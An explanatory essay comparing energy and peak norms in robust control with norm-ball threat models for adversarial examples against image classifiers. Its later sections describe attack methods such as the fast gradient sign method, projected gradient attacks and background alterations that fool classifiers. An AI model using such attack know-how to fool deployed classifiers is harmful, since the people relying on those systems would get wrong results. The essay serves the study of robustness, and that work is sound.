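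The limit of √3, or 1.73, comes from the opponent's plan that makes full correction the best reply. In this plan, each push is half the boat's current distance, so from a starting distance x the pushes are x/2, x/4, x/8 and so on, with a total energy of x²/3. If x is greater than √3, the plan needs more energy than the budget of 1 allows, and a designer who still prepares for it corrects too strongly. From a distance of 5, the H-infinity controller has a worst-case cost of 52, compared with 48 for the optimal controller.

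With several state variables, the region where the linear controller is optimal is an ellipsoid. Mannini and Rawlings show that this region shrinks with the square root of the remaining energy budget, so the controller has to track how much energy the disturbance has used. Because storing the best action for every combination of state and budget would be impractical, they search for the best penalty on disturbance energy at each step, which took about ten seconds for a system with 300 state variables. In some systems, the region shrinks to a single point. In one example from Mannini and colleagues, the H-infinity controller corrects four times as strongly as the linear-quadratic regulator but is optimal only when the state is exactly zero.

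Mannini and colleagues also simulated both controllers for 12,000 steps. With the boat starting at a distance of 5, the nonlinear controller initially saved about 8 percent, but the saving disappeared once the boat entered the linear region, because no push of at most 1 could drive it out again. In a second system, the linear region extended only to 0.83, so a single push of 1 from rest could move the system out of it, and a saving of 8 percent persisted. These simulations gave the disturbance a new budget of 1 at every step, so its total energy could run into the thousands. The results therefore show how the controllers perform under a limit on each push, but don't test the guarantee for a fixed total.

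Mannini and Rawlings solved the problem with a hard limit on the disturbance at each step and the same kind of squared cost. The optimal controller is again nonlinear, and it needs a separate Lagrange multiplier for each remaining step. In a scalar example over 100 steps, they compared a limit of 1 on each squared disturbance with a limit of 100 on their sum. Under the total limit, the Riccati solution settled between its H-infinity and linear-quadratic values if the system started far enough from zero. Under the step-by-step limits, it stayed close to its H-infinity value for most of the run, wherever the system started. They found this behavior in every case they tested with a constant step limit but have not proved when it holds. If it holds widely, H-infinity control is a better choice against persistent disturbances than its finite-energy derivation suggests, as long as the cost is a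 sum of squares.

None of these three papers puts hard limits on the state in the problems it solves, and a bound on the total cost is a weak substitute. A cost of at most 48 only shows that the boat stays within √48, or about 6.9, of the track. A direct calculation shows that it stays within about 2.2 after the first correction.

### Input-to-state stability

Nonlinear control has a standard property for systems that stay close to rest under small bounded disturbances. A system is input-to-state stable if its state always satisfies

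|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + α(the largest |w| so far).

The function β describes the effect of the starting state, which increases with |x(0)| and decays to zero over time. The function α is zero at zero and increases without limit. For a stable linear system, α can be a straight line, and its smallest possible slope is the peak gain from disturbance to state. For x′ = −x³ + w, starting from rest, α is the cube root.

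Input-to-state stability limits the state's peak by the disturbance's peak, so it seems unrelated to a finite energy gain. The cubic system, for example, is input-to-state stable but has no finite energy gain. A constant disturbance of size c, applied for a very long time, holds the state near the cube root of c, so the ratio of the state's energy norm to the disturbance's is about c to the power −2/3. This ratio is about 100 for c = 0.001 and grows without limit as c shrinks.

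But suppose the engineer records y = x³ instead of x. The rate of change of x⁴/4 is −y² + yw, which is at most −y²/2 + w²/2. Since x⁴/4 starts at zero and cannot become negative, the energy of y never exceeds the energy of w. The system therefore has an energy gain of 1 from w to y.

Grüne, Sontag and Wirth, in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, proved that some change of variables works for every input-to-state stable system, except possibly those with four or five state variables. The new state y and the new disturbance v satisfy

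∫|y|² dt ≤ |y(0)|² + ∫|v|² dt.

Conversely, any system that satisfies this inequality is input-to-state stable. The proof starts from a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from rest that decreases whenever the state is large compared with the disturbance. Grüne and colleagues rescale this function so that it decreases exponentially. They then use a nonlinear change of coordinates to turn the surfaces on which the function is constant into spheres, and finally rescale the disturbance.

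Dimensions 4 and 5 were exceptions because of the step that bends surfaces into spheres. With four state variables, the surfaces are three-dimensional, and this step required the Poincaré conjecture, which was open when Grüne and colleagues wrote in 1998. Grigori Perelman's proof, posted in 2002 and 2003, removed the obstacle in dimension 4. With five state variables, the surfaces are four-dimensional. Michael Freedman's 1982 work shows that they can be turned into spheres continuously, but the theorem needs this to be done smoothly. Perelman's proof does not settle whether that is always possible, a question known as the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture.

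The theorem shows that the two properties are equivalent, but it doesn't measure how well a particular system resists disturbances, because both coefficients on the right-hand side of the inequality are 1 for every system it covers. An autopilot that turns a push of 1 into an error of 5 therefore gets the same bound as one that turns it into an error of 500, and the difference between them appears only in the change of variables.

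The change of variables also changes which disturbances fit within an energy ball. Suppose that v = w|w|, so that the energy of v is the sum of w⁴. A push of 0.1 for 10,000 seconds and a push of 1 for one second then have the same energy in v, although their energies in w are 100 and 1. A limit on y also has to be converted back to a limit on the ship's heading. Grüne and colleagues see no practical consequences, because finding the right change of variables is no easier than proving stability directly.

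## Which errors in the model does each approach cover?

So far the designer's model of the plant has been exact. Suppose the first section's autopilot leaves slightly more or less of the heading error than the model predicts, so that

z(k) = (0.8 + δ) z(k − 1) + w(k).

This is the same as z(k) = 0.8 z(k − 1) + w(k) + p(k), where p(k) = δ z(k − 1). The original model is now correct, and the mistake is treated as an extra push p. Unlike the wind, this push comes from the ship's own heading error through feedback, so the designer can't state its size in advance. But the designer can limit the gain, which is the ratio of the push's size to the size of the heading error that causes it. Measuring both sizes with a norm for disturbances gives a norm for model errors.

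### The small-gain theorem

Let Δ be the model error, q its input and p its output. Let M be the known system that leads from p back to q, and r the effect of outside disturbances on q. Then

q = Mp + r and p = Δq.

The small-gain theorem states that if M and Δ are stable and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable. The proof takes one line:

‖q‖ ≤ ‖M‖ ‖p‖ + ‖r‖ ≤ ‖M‖ ‖Δ‖ ‖q‖ + ‖r‖, so ‖q‖ ≤ ‖r‖ / (1 − ‖M‖ ‖Δ‖).

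The last step requires ‖q‖ to be finite. We can ensure this by applying the argument to only the first T steps, which later events cannot affect. The resulting bound holds for every T, so it holds for the whole signal.

The proof uses only the definition of a gain and the triangle inequality, so it works for both the energy gain and the peak gain, even if Δ is nonlinear or changes over time. For the autopilot, M has a gain of 5 under both norms, so the loop is stable whenever |δ| is below 0.2. This limit is exact for positive δ, since the heading error stops shrinking at 0.2. But the theorem doesn't account for the sign of the error, so the limit is far too strict for negative δ, where the loop is stable even at a constant δ of −1.5.

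### Physical errors

Engineers often leave fast dynamics out of a model, such as the flexing of a hull or a short delay in the rudder. They usually know how large the resulting error is at each frequency, which suits the energy gain. Doyle and colleagues give an example in which the plant has an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds. They cover the error with a weight, a filter whose frequency response is at least as large as the relative error at every frequency. The error is at most 10 percent at 1 radian per second, where the weight allows 21 percent, and can reach 200 percent at high frequencies, where the weight allows up to 210 percent. The peak-gain theory can use weights too, but the designer then has to bound the error's summed impulse response, which frequency measurements don't give directly.

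The error from a time-varying coefficient or a saturating rudder does not depend on past inputs. If such an error never exceeds a fixed multiple of its present input, that multiple bounds its gain under both norms, so either test applies. Suppose the rudder stops at 2 units and the autopilot never commands more than 2.5. The missing part is at most 0.5 out of 2.5, a gain of 0.2. If the autopilot could command any amount, the gain would be 1, so a limit on the peak of the signals is valuable here.

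Rounding fits poorly into this scheme because the error can be as large as the signal. A compass that displays whole degrees turns 0.4 degrees into 0, which makes the gain 1. It is better to treat the rounding error as an outside disturbance with a peak bound, as before.

The rolling ship from the section on worst disturbances shows how much the class of errors matters. A ship's restoring force changes as waves pass along the hull, so let the roll z follow

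z″ + 0.2 z′ + (1 + δ) z = w.

| What the designer assumes about δ | Safe size of δ |
|---|---|
| constant | below 1 |
| varies over time in any way, no memory | below 0.31 |
| any error with bounded energy gain | below 0.20 |
| any error with bounded peak gain | below 0.16 |

The last two rows are the reciprocals of the ship's energy gain, 5.03, and its peak gain, 6.39. The energy limit of 0.20 is correct for errors with memory, because a force one fifth as large as the roll, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, can cancel the damping completely. If the restoring force is known to have no memory, the energy test underestimates the true margin by about a third, and the peak test underestimates it by half.

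The energy test can also establish stability under disturbances that never end. For model errors without memory, a finite energy gain from the disturbance to the full state is enough for input-to-state stability (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time*).

### Passing one test and failing the other

With one scalar error, a system that passes the peak test for errors of a given size also passes the energy test for that size, because its energy gain never exceeds its peak gain. A system that passes the energy test can still fail the peak test. For example, the earlier all-pass system with a = 0.9 has an energy gain of 1 and a peak gain of 2.8, so it passes the energy test for all errors with an energy gain below 1, but passes the peak test only for errors with a peak gain below 0.36.

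Errors just above the lower limit can destabilise this loop. One such error, with a peak gain of 0.4, stores the largest value its input has reached and outputs 0.4 times that value, reversing the sign every 50 steps. The output of M almost settles during each 50 steps of constant input, then jumps to about 1.11 times the stored value when the sign reverses. The error stores this new value, so the signals grow by about 11 percent every 50 steps without limit. A single pulse makes the error produce a nonzero output forever, so its energy gain is infinite and the energy test doesn't cover it.

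Few physical components behave like this. If the designer knows that the error is linear and does not change over time, any peak gain below 1 is safe here, because the error's energy gain is also below 1. The peak test would fail to approve almost two thirds of that safe range. Relying on the energy test when the designer knows only that the peak gain is below 0.9 is more dangerous, because the designer may approve a loop that can diverge.

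### Several errors at once

Models are usually wrong in several places. Suppose the ship's rudder and compass each have an error. If the designer merges them into one large Δ, the small-gain theorem also covers impossible errors in which the compass signal directly disturbs the rudder. Structured uncertainty keeps the errors separate, and M becomes a matrix of systems. For example, M₁₂ leads from the output of the compass error to the input of the rudder error. The designer scales M so that each error has a gain of at most 1.

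In this example, M₁₁ and M₂₂ multiply their inputs by 0.5, M₂₁ multiplies its input by 0.2, and M₁₂ is the all-pass system. The gains are

| | M₁₁ | M₁₂ | M₂₁ | M₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy gain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Peak gain | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For energy gains, the standard tool is the structured singular value, μ. At each frequency, M is a matrix of complex numbers. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define

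μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest structured Δ that makes I − MΔ singular),

and set μ to 0 if no such Δ exists. When I − MΔ is singular, the loop can sustain a signal without any input. The loop is stable for all fixed linear errors with energy gain at most 1 exactly when μ is below 1 at every frequency.

Since μ is hard to compute directly, engineers usually compute an upper bound by changing the units of each channel. Multiplying the signals in channel 2 by d changes M₁₂ to M₁₂/d and M₂₁ to d M₂₁ without affecting the stability of the loop. In the original units, the largest gain of the whole matrix is 1.24, which fails the test. With d = √5, both off-diagonal gains become 0.447, and the largest gain falls to 0.5 + 0.447 = 0.947, which passes. Here the bound equals μ, because at zero frequency two constant errors of size 1/0.947 make I − MΔ singular.

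Meinsma, Shrivastava and Fu (1997), in *A Dual Formulation of Mixed μ*, proved that such a bound is guaranteed to equal μ if and only if 2r + f ≤ 3, where r is the number of repeated scalar errors (each a single unknown number that appears in several channels) and f is the number of full errors (which have no internal structure). Packard and Doyle report that in early engineering practice the bound was usually within a few percent of a lower bound on μ. But *The gap between complex structured singular value and its upper bound* proves that the ratio of the bound to μ can be arbitrarily large.

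If one choice of units works for the upper bound at all frequencies, as in the example, the loop also tolerates nonlinear and time-varying errors whose energy gain is at most 1. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) reports an argument that an upper bound of this kind makes more physical sense than μ, because real errors nearly always vary a little over time.

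Khammash and Pearson solved the corresponding problem for peak gains in a 1991 paper, which Pearson (1995) reprints in *Robust Control System Design*. They form the matrix of peak gains and look at its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The loop is stable for all time-varying errors with peak gain at most 1 if and only if this number is below 1. In the example it is

0.5 + √(2.8 × 0.2) = 1.25,

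so the system fails, although it passed the energy test. It tolerates errors with peak gains below 0.80.

To see why the condition works, let x₁ and x₂ be the peaks of the signals that enter the two errors. Neither error can increase a peak, so

x₁ ≤ 0.5 x₁ + 2.8 x₂ + r₁ and x₂ ≤ 0.2 x₁ + 0.5 x₂ + r₂,

where r₁ and r₂ come from outside disturbances. If the spectral radius is below 1, these inequalities limit both peaks. If it is 1 or more, they allow unlimited growth, and Khammash and Pearson construct errors that produce it by driving each channel with its worst pattern of signs. They also prove that admitting nonlinear errors leaves the condition unchanged.

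Packard and Doyle compare the three tests. Any system that passes the peak test also passes the energy test with constant units, and any system that passes that energy test also passes the μ test. The gaps between the tests can be arbitrarily large.

### From stability to performance

A stable loop may still perform badly. Both theories turn performance into a stability question by adding a fictitious error that feeds the output z back to the disturbance w. The gain from w to z stays below 1 for all permitted errors exactly when the enlarged loop is stable for all permitted errors.

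In the example, let channel 1 now lead from the wind's push to the heading error, so that only the compass error is real. Balakrishnan and Boyd give a formula for the worst-case peak gain, which here is

0.5 + 2.8 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.62,

compared with 0.5 for a perfect compass. The corresponding worst-case energy gain is 0.9.

A numerical example from Khammash and Pearson shows why a designer should include the model error from the start. They multiplied a fixed error weight by a factor r and compared three designs. The first was designed without considering the error. It achieved a peak gain of 0.73 for the exact model but guaranteed stability only up to r = 0.14, while other controllers could reach 2.9. The second minimised the peak gain for the exact model, subject to stability for all permitted errors. Its worst-case gain approached 1,000 for r above about 2.2, because the optimiser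 left only a thousandth of the stability margin. The third minimised the worst-case gain, and it performed far better under errors and only slightly worse for the exact model.

When the model has many errors, this kind of design is hard under either norm, and engineers usually alternate between choosing scaling factors and choosing the controller. Pearson considers the peak version simpler because its scaling factors are constants instead of functions of frequency. In one special case, *Robust Performance Guarantees for System Level Synthesis* (2019) turns the Khammash–Pearson condition into convex constraints on the closed-loop response, so bisection can find the best guaranteed peak gain to any desired accuracy.

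### Recent work on uncertain and nonlinear systems

The Khammash–Pearson condition covers every error with a given peak gain, but a designer often knows more, for example that an unknown coefficient is constant. In *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints*, Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2022) express such knowledge as inequalities between sums of squares and products of the error's input and output. To handle disturbances that never end, they discount the past by a factor ρ at each step. A disturbance with a peak of 1 then has a discounted energy of at most 1/(1 − ρ), however long it lasts. For each ρ, a convex program gives an upper bound on the worst-case peak gain, and a search over ρ finds the smallest bound.

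Schwenkel and colleagues (2025) use the same approach to design controllers for the energy gain, the peak gain, the energy-to-peak gain or a mixture of them. Their algorithm alternates between improving the analysis and improving the controller, and its guarantee never gets worse from one step to the next. It may not find the best controller, since no convex method is known for the general problem.

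In *Polyhedral Estimation of L1 and L∞ Incremental Gains of Nonlinear Systems*, Kousoulidis and Forni (2022) bound how far apart two outputs of a nonlinear system can get when the two inputs differ by at most a given amount. They look for a polyhedron that always contains the difference between the two states. Once they fix its shape, a linear program gives the bound. The method needs a finite list of matrices whose weighted averages include every local linear approximation of the system, but they give no general procedure for finding a good list.

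Two 2022 papers extend the spectral-radius idea to large networks. *ν-Analysis* replaces each system in the network with its summed absolute impulse response and tests the resulting constant matrix. *Distributed Robust Control for Systems with Structured Uncertainties* gives distributed design algorithms based on the same kind of matrix and lets the designer measure performance and model errors with different norms.

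### Positive systems

In a positive system, nonnegative inputs and starting states always lead to nonnegative states and outputs. Miller, Dai and colleagues (2023) list population models, chemical networks and queues as examples in *Data-Driven Control of Positive Linear Systems using Linear Programming*. The impulse response of a positive system is never negative, so its peak gain, like the autopilot's, is the frequency response at zero frequency.

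The peak gain is also the solution of a small linear program. Suppose that at each step a first tank keeps half its water and passes 30 percent to a second tank, which keeps 80 percent of its own. Up to 1 unit flows into the first tank per step. Levels v₁ and v₂ are ceilings that the water can never exceed if

v₁ ≥ 0.5 v₁ + 1 and v₂ ≥ 0.3 v₁ + 0.8 v₂.

The lowest such ceilings are 2 and 3, so the peak gain from the inflow to the second tank's level is 3. Miller and colleagues use such linear programs to design controllers from recorded data. If the noise in the recording has a known peak bound, the plants that could have produced the data form a polyhedron, and the program minimises an upper bound on the peak gain that holds for all of them.

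The energy test and the peak test also conflict much less for positive systems. *A Convex Characterization of Robust Stability* (2015) proves that for these systems the upper bound on μ is exact for the most common error structures. *Stability and performance analysis of linear positive systems with delays* (2017) uses constant scalings to obtain exact stability tests for error bounds in the 1-norm, 2-norm or infinity-norm. In the rudder and compass example, replacing the all-pass system with a positive system that has the same response to a constant input would reduce the peak gain of M₁₂ from 2.8 to 1. The energy and peak tests would then both give 0.947.

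## What do norm balls rule in and out for adversarial examples?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier return the wrong label. In the most studied kind, the attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and changes it so little that a person would still give it the same label. The change, written δ, acts as the disturbance. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and by how much, and the usual one limits δ to a norm ball.

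CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is a common test set. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. These numbers take the place of time steps. An L-infinity ball of radius ε lets each number change by up to ε, just as a peak bound limits each push on the ship. An L2 ball limits the energy norm of the whole change, so the attacker can spread the change over many pixels or concentrate it on a few.

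### A linear classifier

The simplest classifier computes a score from the pixel values x,

s = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ + b,

and picks one of two labels by the sign of s. A change δ moves the score by c₁δ₁ + … + cₙδₙ. This is the convolution sum for a system's output at one moment, with the weights c in place of the time-reversed impulse response. The worst cases are therefore the ones derived earlier for systems:

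L-infinity ball of radius ε: the score moves by at most ε‖c‖₁

L2 ball of radius ε: the score moves by at most ε‖c‖₂

The sum of the absolute weights, ‖c‖₁, is the peak gain from picture to score, and ‖c‖₂ is the energy-to-peak gain. As before, the worst change in the L-infinity ball follows the signs of the weights, and the worst change in the L2 ball is proportional to the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the sign rule into an attack on neural networks. A network has no fixed weights from pixel to score, so they used the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the picture:

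δ = ε · sign(∇J).

The fast gradient sign method, which uses only the signs of the gradient, is the switching signal from the section on worst disturbances. For a linear classifier, it finds the exact worst disturbance. One linear model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent on ordinary digits and 99 percent after a change of 0.25 per pixel. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the L2 counterpart, which scales the gradient instead of taking its signs.

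Whether the L-infinity ball or the L2 ball does more harm depends on how the classifier's weights are spread. The table compares two linear classifiers under two common limits for CIFAR-10, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5.

| Weights | ‖c‖₁ | ‖c‖₂ | Largest change in score, L-infinity ball | Largest change in score, L2 ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 30.7 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
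| 10 weights of size 0.175, the rest zero | 1.75 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.28 |

Random changes do far less harm than worst-case ones. If a coin toss decides the sign of each change of 8/255, the first classifier's score moves by only about 0.017, a fifty-fifth of the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same gap in practice. One of their networks, trained without any defence, misclassified 89.4 percent of gradient-sign examples. Training with random changes of full size lowered this only to 86.2 percent, while training on gradient-sign examples lowered it to 17.9 percent.

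For a linear classifier with weights c, training against the worst change in an L-infinity ball of radius ε amounts to subtracting ε‖c‖₁ from the classifier's margin on each picture. This favours weights with a small l1 norm, just as l1 control favours impulse responses with a small l1 norm. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the penalty fades once the classifier is confident enough, while an ordinary penalty on the weights would not.

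They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The attack's success is some evidence for this, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its gradient-sign counterpart crosses many of the regions where the network is linear, and typically more than a line in a random direction does. So the sign rule is only a first approximation to the worst case for deep networks.

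### The energy gain of a layer

A single score is one number, so its energy norm equals its peak. The energy gain becomes a separate quantity only for a layer with many outputs, where it is the largest singular value of the layer's weight matrix. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used this value to bound how much a network can amplify a small L2 change. For a convolutional layer, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, the paper used Parseval's theorem to express the largest singular value as a maximum over spatial frequencies. This maximum is the H-infinity norm with position in place of time.

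After each of these layers, negative values are set to zero. This cannot push two signals further apart, so the product of the layers' gains bounds the gain of the network. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the eight layer bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, even without the network's normalisation steps. A bound that large does not show that harmful changes exist, because a layer may never produce the input that the next layer amplifies most. Szegedy and colleagues note that only a small bound is informative, because it rules out adversarial examples.

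### The two balls on CIFAR-10

| Change to the picture | Largest change, in 255ths | L2 norm | Within L-infinity radius 8/255? | Within L2 radius 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every value by 2/255 | 2 | 0.43 | yes | yes |
| 254 values by 8/255 | 8 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| every value by 8/255 | 8 | 1.74 | yes | no |
| one value by 127/255 | 127 | 0.50 | no | yes |
| every value brighter by 20/255 | 20 | 4.35 | no | no |
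| white 5 × 5 square on a black background | 255 | 8.66 | no | no |
| picture with a black and a white half, shifted by one pixel | 255 | 9.80 | no | no |

Neither ball contains the other. A corner of the L-infinity ball has L2 norm (8/255) × √3,072, or 1.74, more than three times the L2 radius. An attacker in the L2 ball can change at most 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 each, but could instead change a single value by half its range.

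A control designer can replace an energy-bounded set of disturbances with a larger peak-bounded set, or the reverse, and accept a somewhat more conservative design. This hardly works for adversarial images. An L2 ball large enough to contain the L-infinity ball also allows the attacker to turn one black pixel white. An L-infinity ball large enough to contain the L2 ball has radius 0.5, which allows the attacker to turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

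### Where the radii came from

For each picture, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change that made the network return a chosen wrong label, rather than fixing a radius in advance. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet accuracy was still 51 percent.

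Goodfellow and colleagues justified their L-infinity radius by the precision of digital images. An ordinary image stores 8 bits per value and discards anything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. A control engineer would bound the rounding error of the ship's compass in the same way, from the instrument's data sheet. But Goodfellow and colleagues used a radius of 0.25 in their experiments on handwritten digits, on the grounds that each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and people can still read the altered digits.

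Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the field its standard minimax problem:

minimise over θ the average, over pictures, of the maximum over δ in S of the loss.

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and S for the permitted changes. They wanted S to capture which pictures look alike, and used L-infinity balls of radius 0.3 for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. To approximate the inner maximum, they took many small gradient-sign steps and moved the picture back into the ball whenever it left. Training on these altered pictures gave a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 87.3 percent of unmodified pictures and 45.8 percent of pictures altered by their strongest attack.

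Mądry and colleagues called better notions of similarity an important direction for future work, but the radius became a convention. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the most commonly reported setting in RobustBench, a widely used ranking of defences, is a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, still calls L-infinity attacks the field's standard.

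### Changes that both balls leave out

A person barely notices when a picture shifts by one pixel, but Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that this is usually a large change in every ℓp norm. The same goes for a small rotation, a sticker or a change of background. Real attackers use such changes. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down.

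Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence within its L-infinity ball, against attacks that keep the digit readable but have no limit on the size of the change. Altering only the background pixels reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Drawing random lines across the image also caused errors, after a median of six tries. Enlarging the ball would not have helped, because a ball big enough to include these images also includes images of other digits.

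*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) includes such changes in a test for larger photographs. One of its attacks adds snow and optimises the intensity of the flakes. The optimised snow was lighter than heavy random snow but exposed the classifiers' weaknesses better, so the distinction between worst-case and typical disturbances doesn't depend on a norm ball.

### Changes that alter the right answer

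A norm ball can also contain pictures whose true label has changed, and a classifier that is robust throughout the ball has to get them wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to make such pictures by altering handwritten digits. Their program took a digit, found a similar-looking example of a different digit, and moved the first towards the second as far as the ball allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

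Within an L-infinity radius of 0.3, the program succeeded for 21 of 100 digits. Within 0.4, it succeeded for 37, and the hand edits succeeded 88 percent of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier mathematically proven to keep the correct label for 87 percent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures, the classifier returned the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with the people only 63 percent of the time. On the hand-edited pictures, it agreed with them 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, which is the wrong property for pictures in which people now see a different digit.

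Training for robustness made this problem worse. On the label-changing pictures within radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33 percent of the time, and a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues never did. The failure doesn't show up in ordinary test scores because the standard digits are clean and centred. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this collection, even after changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

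In these experiments, digits tolerate much larger changes than photographs do, so the figures do not transfer directly to 8/255, the usual radius for CIFAR-10. For that dataset, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people, and mention defences that aim for 32/255. Even 8/255 may be large enough to mislead people. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a standard suite of attacks to 73.71 percent. People shown the attacked pictures that its network still got wrong also failed on many of them, so part of the remaining gap to 100 percent comes from the test rather than the network.

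In control, an oversized disturbance set makes a design too cautious, but every disturbance in it is still unwanted. A ship should hold its heading even under an implausible gust. In classification, an oversized norm ball can include changes that turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5, and the classifier should change its answer in those cases.

### Are norm balls still a useful test?

Gilmer and colleagues reviewed more than fifty papers on defences and found that nearly all of them assumed an attacker who is given a random picture and can change it only within a small norm ball. They looked for, but did not find, a compelling example of a real system whose attackers would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original. Spammers and malware authors, for example, write their inputs from scratch. An attacker who can choose the picture can also submit unmodified ones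 until the classifier makes a mistake, and defences often make this easier. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2 percent of unmodified pictures correctly after ordinary training but only 87.3 percent after training against attacks, so its error rate on them more than doubled.

Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this in a separate subsection, arguing that the number of errors on ordinary pictures matters less to security than whether an attacker can find errors easily and repeat them, and that gradient-sign errors have both properties. On this view, how much accuracy on ordinary pictures to give up should depend on how often attackers appear. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1 percent of inputs came from an attacker.

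Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally meant the norm ball as a toy problem that is easy to score, which is a more modest aim than security. If no change in the ball can alter the true label, every picture in it has the same label as the original, so nobody has to label the attacked pictures by hand.

Another defense of norm balls is that they provide a necessary test. An attacker who can make any change that preserves a picture's content can also make tiny changes, so a classifier that fails inside a small ball also fails against this attacker. This argument holds if the attacker can control individual pixel values, which someone with a sticker cannot, and if every picture in the ball has the same correct label. The second condition is easy to accept at a radius of 1/255 but doubtful for some pictures at 8/255. When it fails, a perfect score is undesirable because it would require the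 classifier to mislabel some pictures.

A system that passes a test within one norm ball may still be insecure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends judging a defence within the norm and radius it states. An attack outside them is useful to know about but doesn't refute the defence's claim. Likewise, a disturbance that exceeds the assumed bound doesn't refute a guarantee in worst-case control.

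### Measuring similarity in other ways

If the norm ball stands in for human perception, the obvious remedy is a better measure of perception. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls the relationship between pixel norms and perception "not straightforward" and points to threat models that use learned distances instead. *DASH* (2025) combines several norm-based attacks and sets the budget with measures of image quality. These measures include SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS, which compares the responses that two images cause inside a trained neural network.

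Others keep the norm and add a constraint. An l1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) caps this concentration, much as a control designer adds a rate limit to an energy bound. It also measures LPIPS, a learned perceptual distance, but does not treat a lower value as evidence that people cannot see the change. That caution is right, because LPIPS relies on a neural network that may itself miss changes people can see.

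Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the task if pictures with the same true label are always closer to each other than to pictures with a different one. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, every new picture could be classified correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. A threat model based on an imperfect distance can still improve on pixel norms, but it will include some pictures whose true label has changed and exclude some whose label has not.

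### Where the comparison with control fails

The mathematics of the linear score carries over exactly, but much of what makes the choice of norm important in control does not apply to pictures. A picture has a fixed number of values, so a disturbance cannot last forever and all its norms are finite. The number of values still matters, as the length of a voyage does. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a corner of the 8/255 ball has an L2 norm of 12.2, compared with 1.74 for a 32 × 32 colour picture. An L2 radius therefore means little unless the size of the picture is also given.

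An attack on an image classifier also doesn't unfold over time. The ship's opponent has to plan its pushes in advance, and the autopilot corrects the heading as they arrive. The classifier's attacker sees the whole image and changes it all at once, and the classifier responds once. There is no feedback loop, so stability is not an issue and the trade-offs between controllers discussed earlier do not arise.

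The minimax problem of Mądry and colleagues also averages over pictures before it minimises, unlike the one in control. An autopilot's peak gain holds for every disturbance in the set, on every voyage. The network's robust accuracy is 45.8 percent, so it gets more than half of the test pictures wrong under attack, and it gets about 13 percent wrong even without one.

Control theory and adversarial machine learning differ most in how they choose the radius. In control, a weather record can justify a bound on gusts, and a data sheet can justify a bound on rounding errors. In adversarial machine learning, the radius 8/255 is meant to approximate what people cannot see, or at least would not mind, and is not based on measurements of what attackers do. The evidence above shows that it is a poor approximation in both directions.

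### Language models

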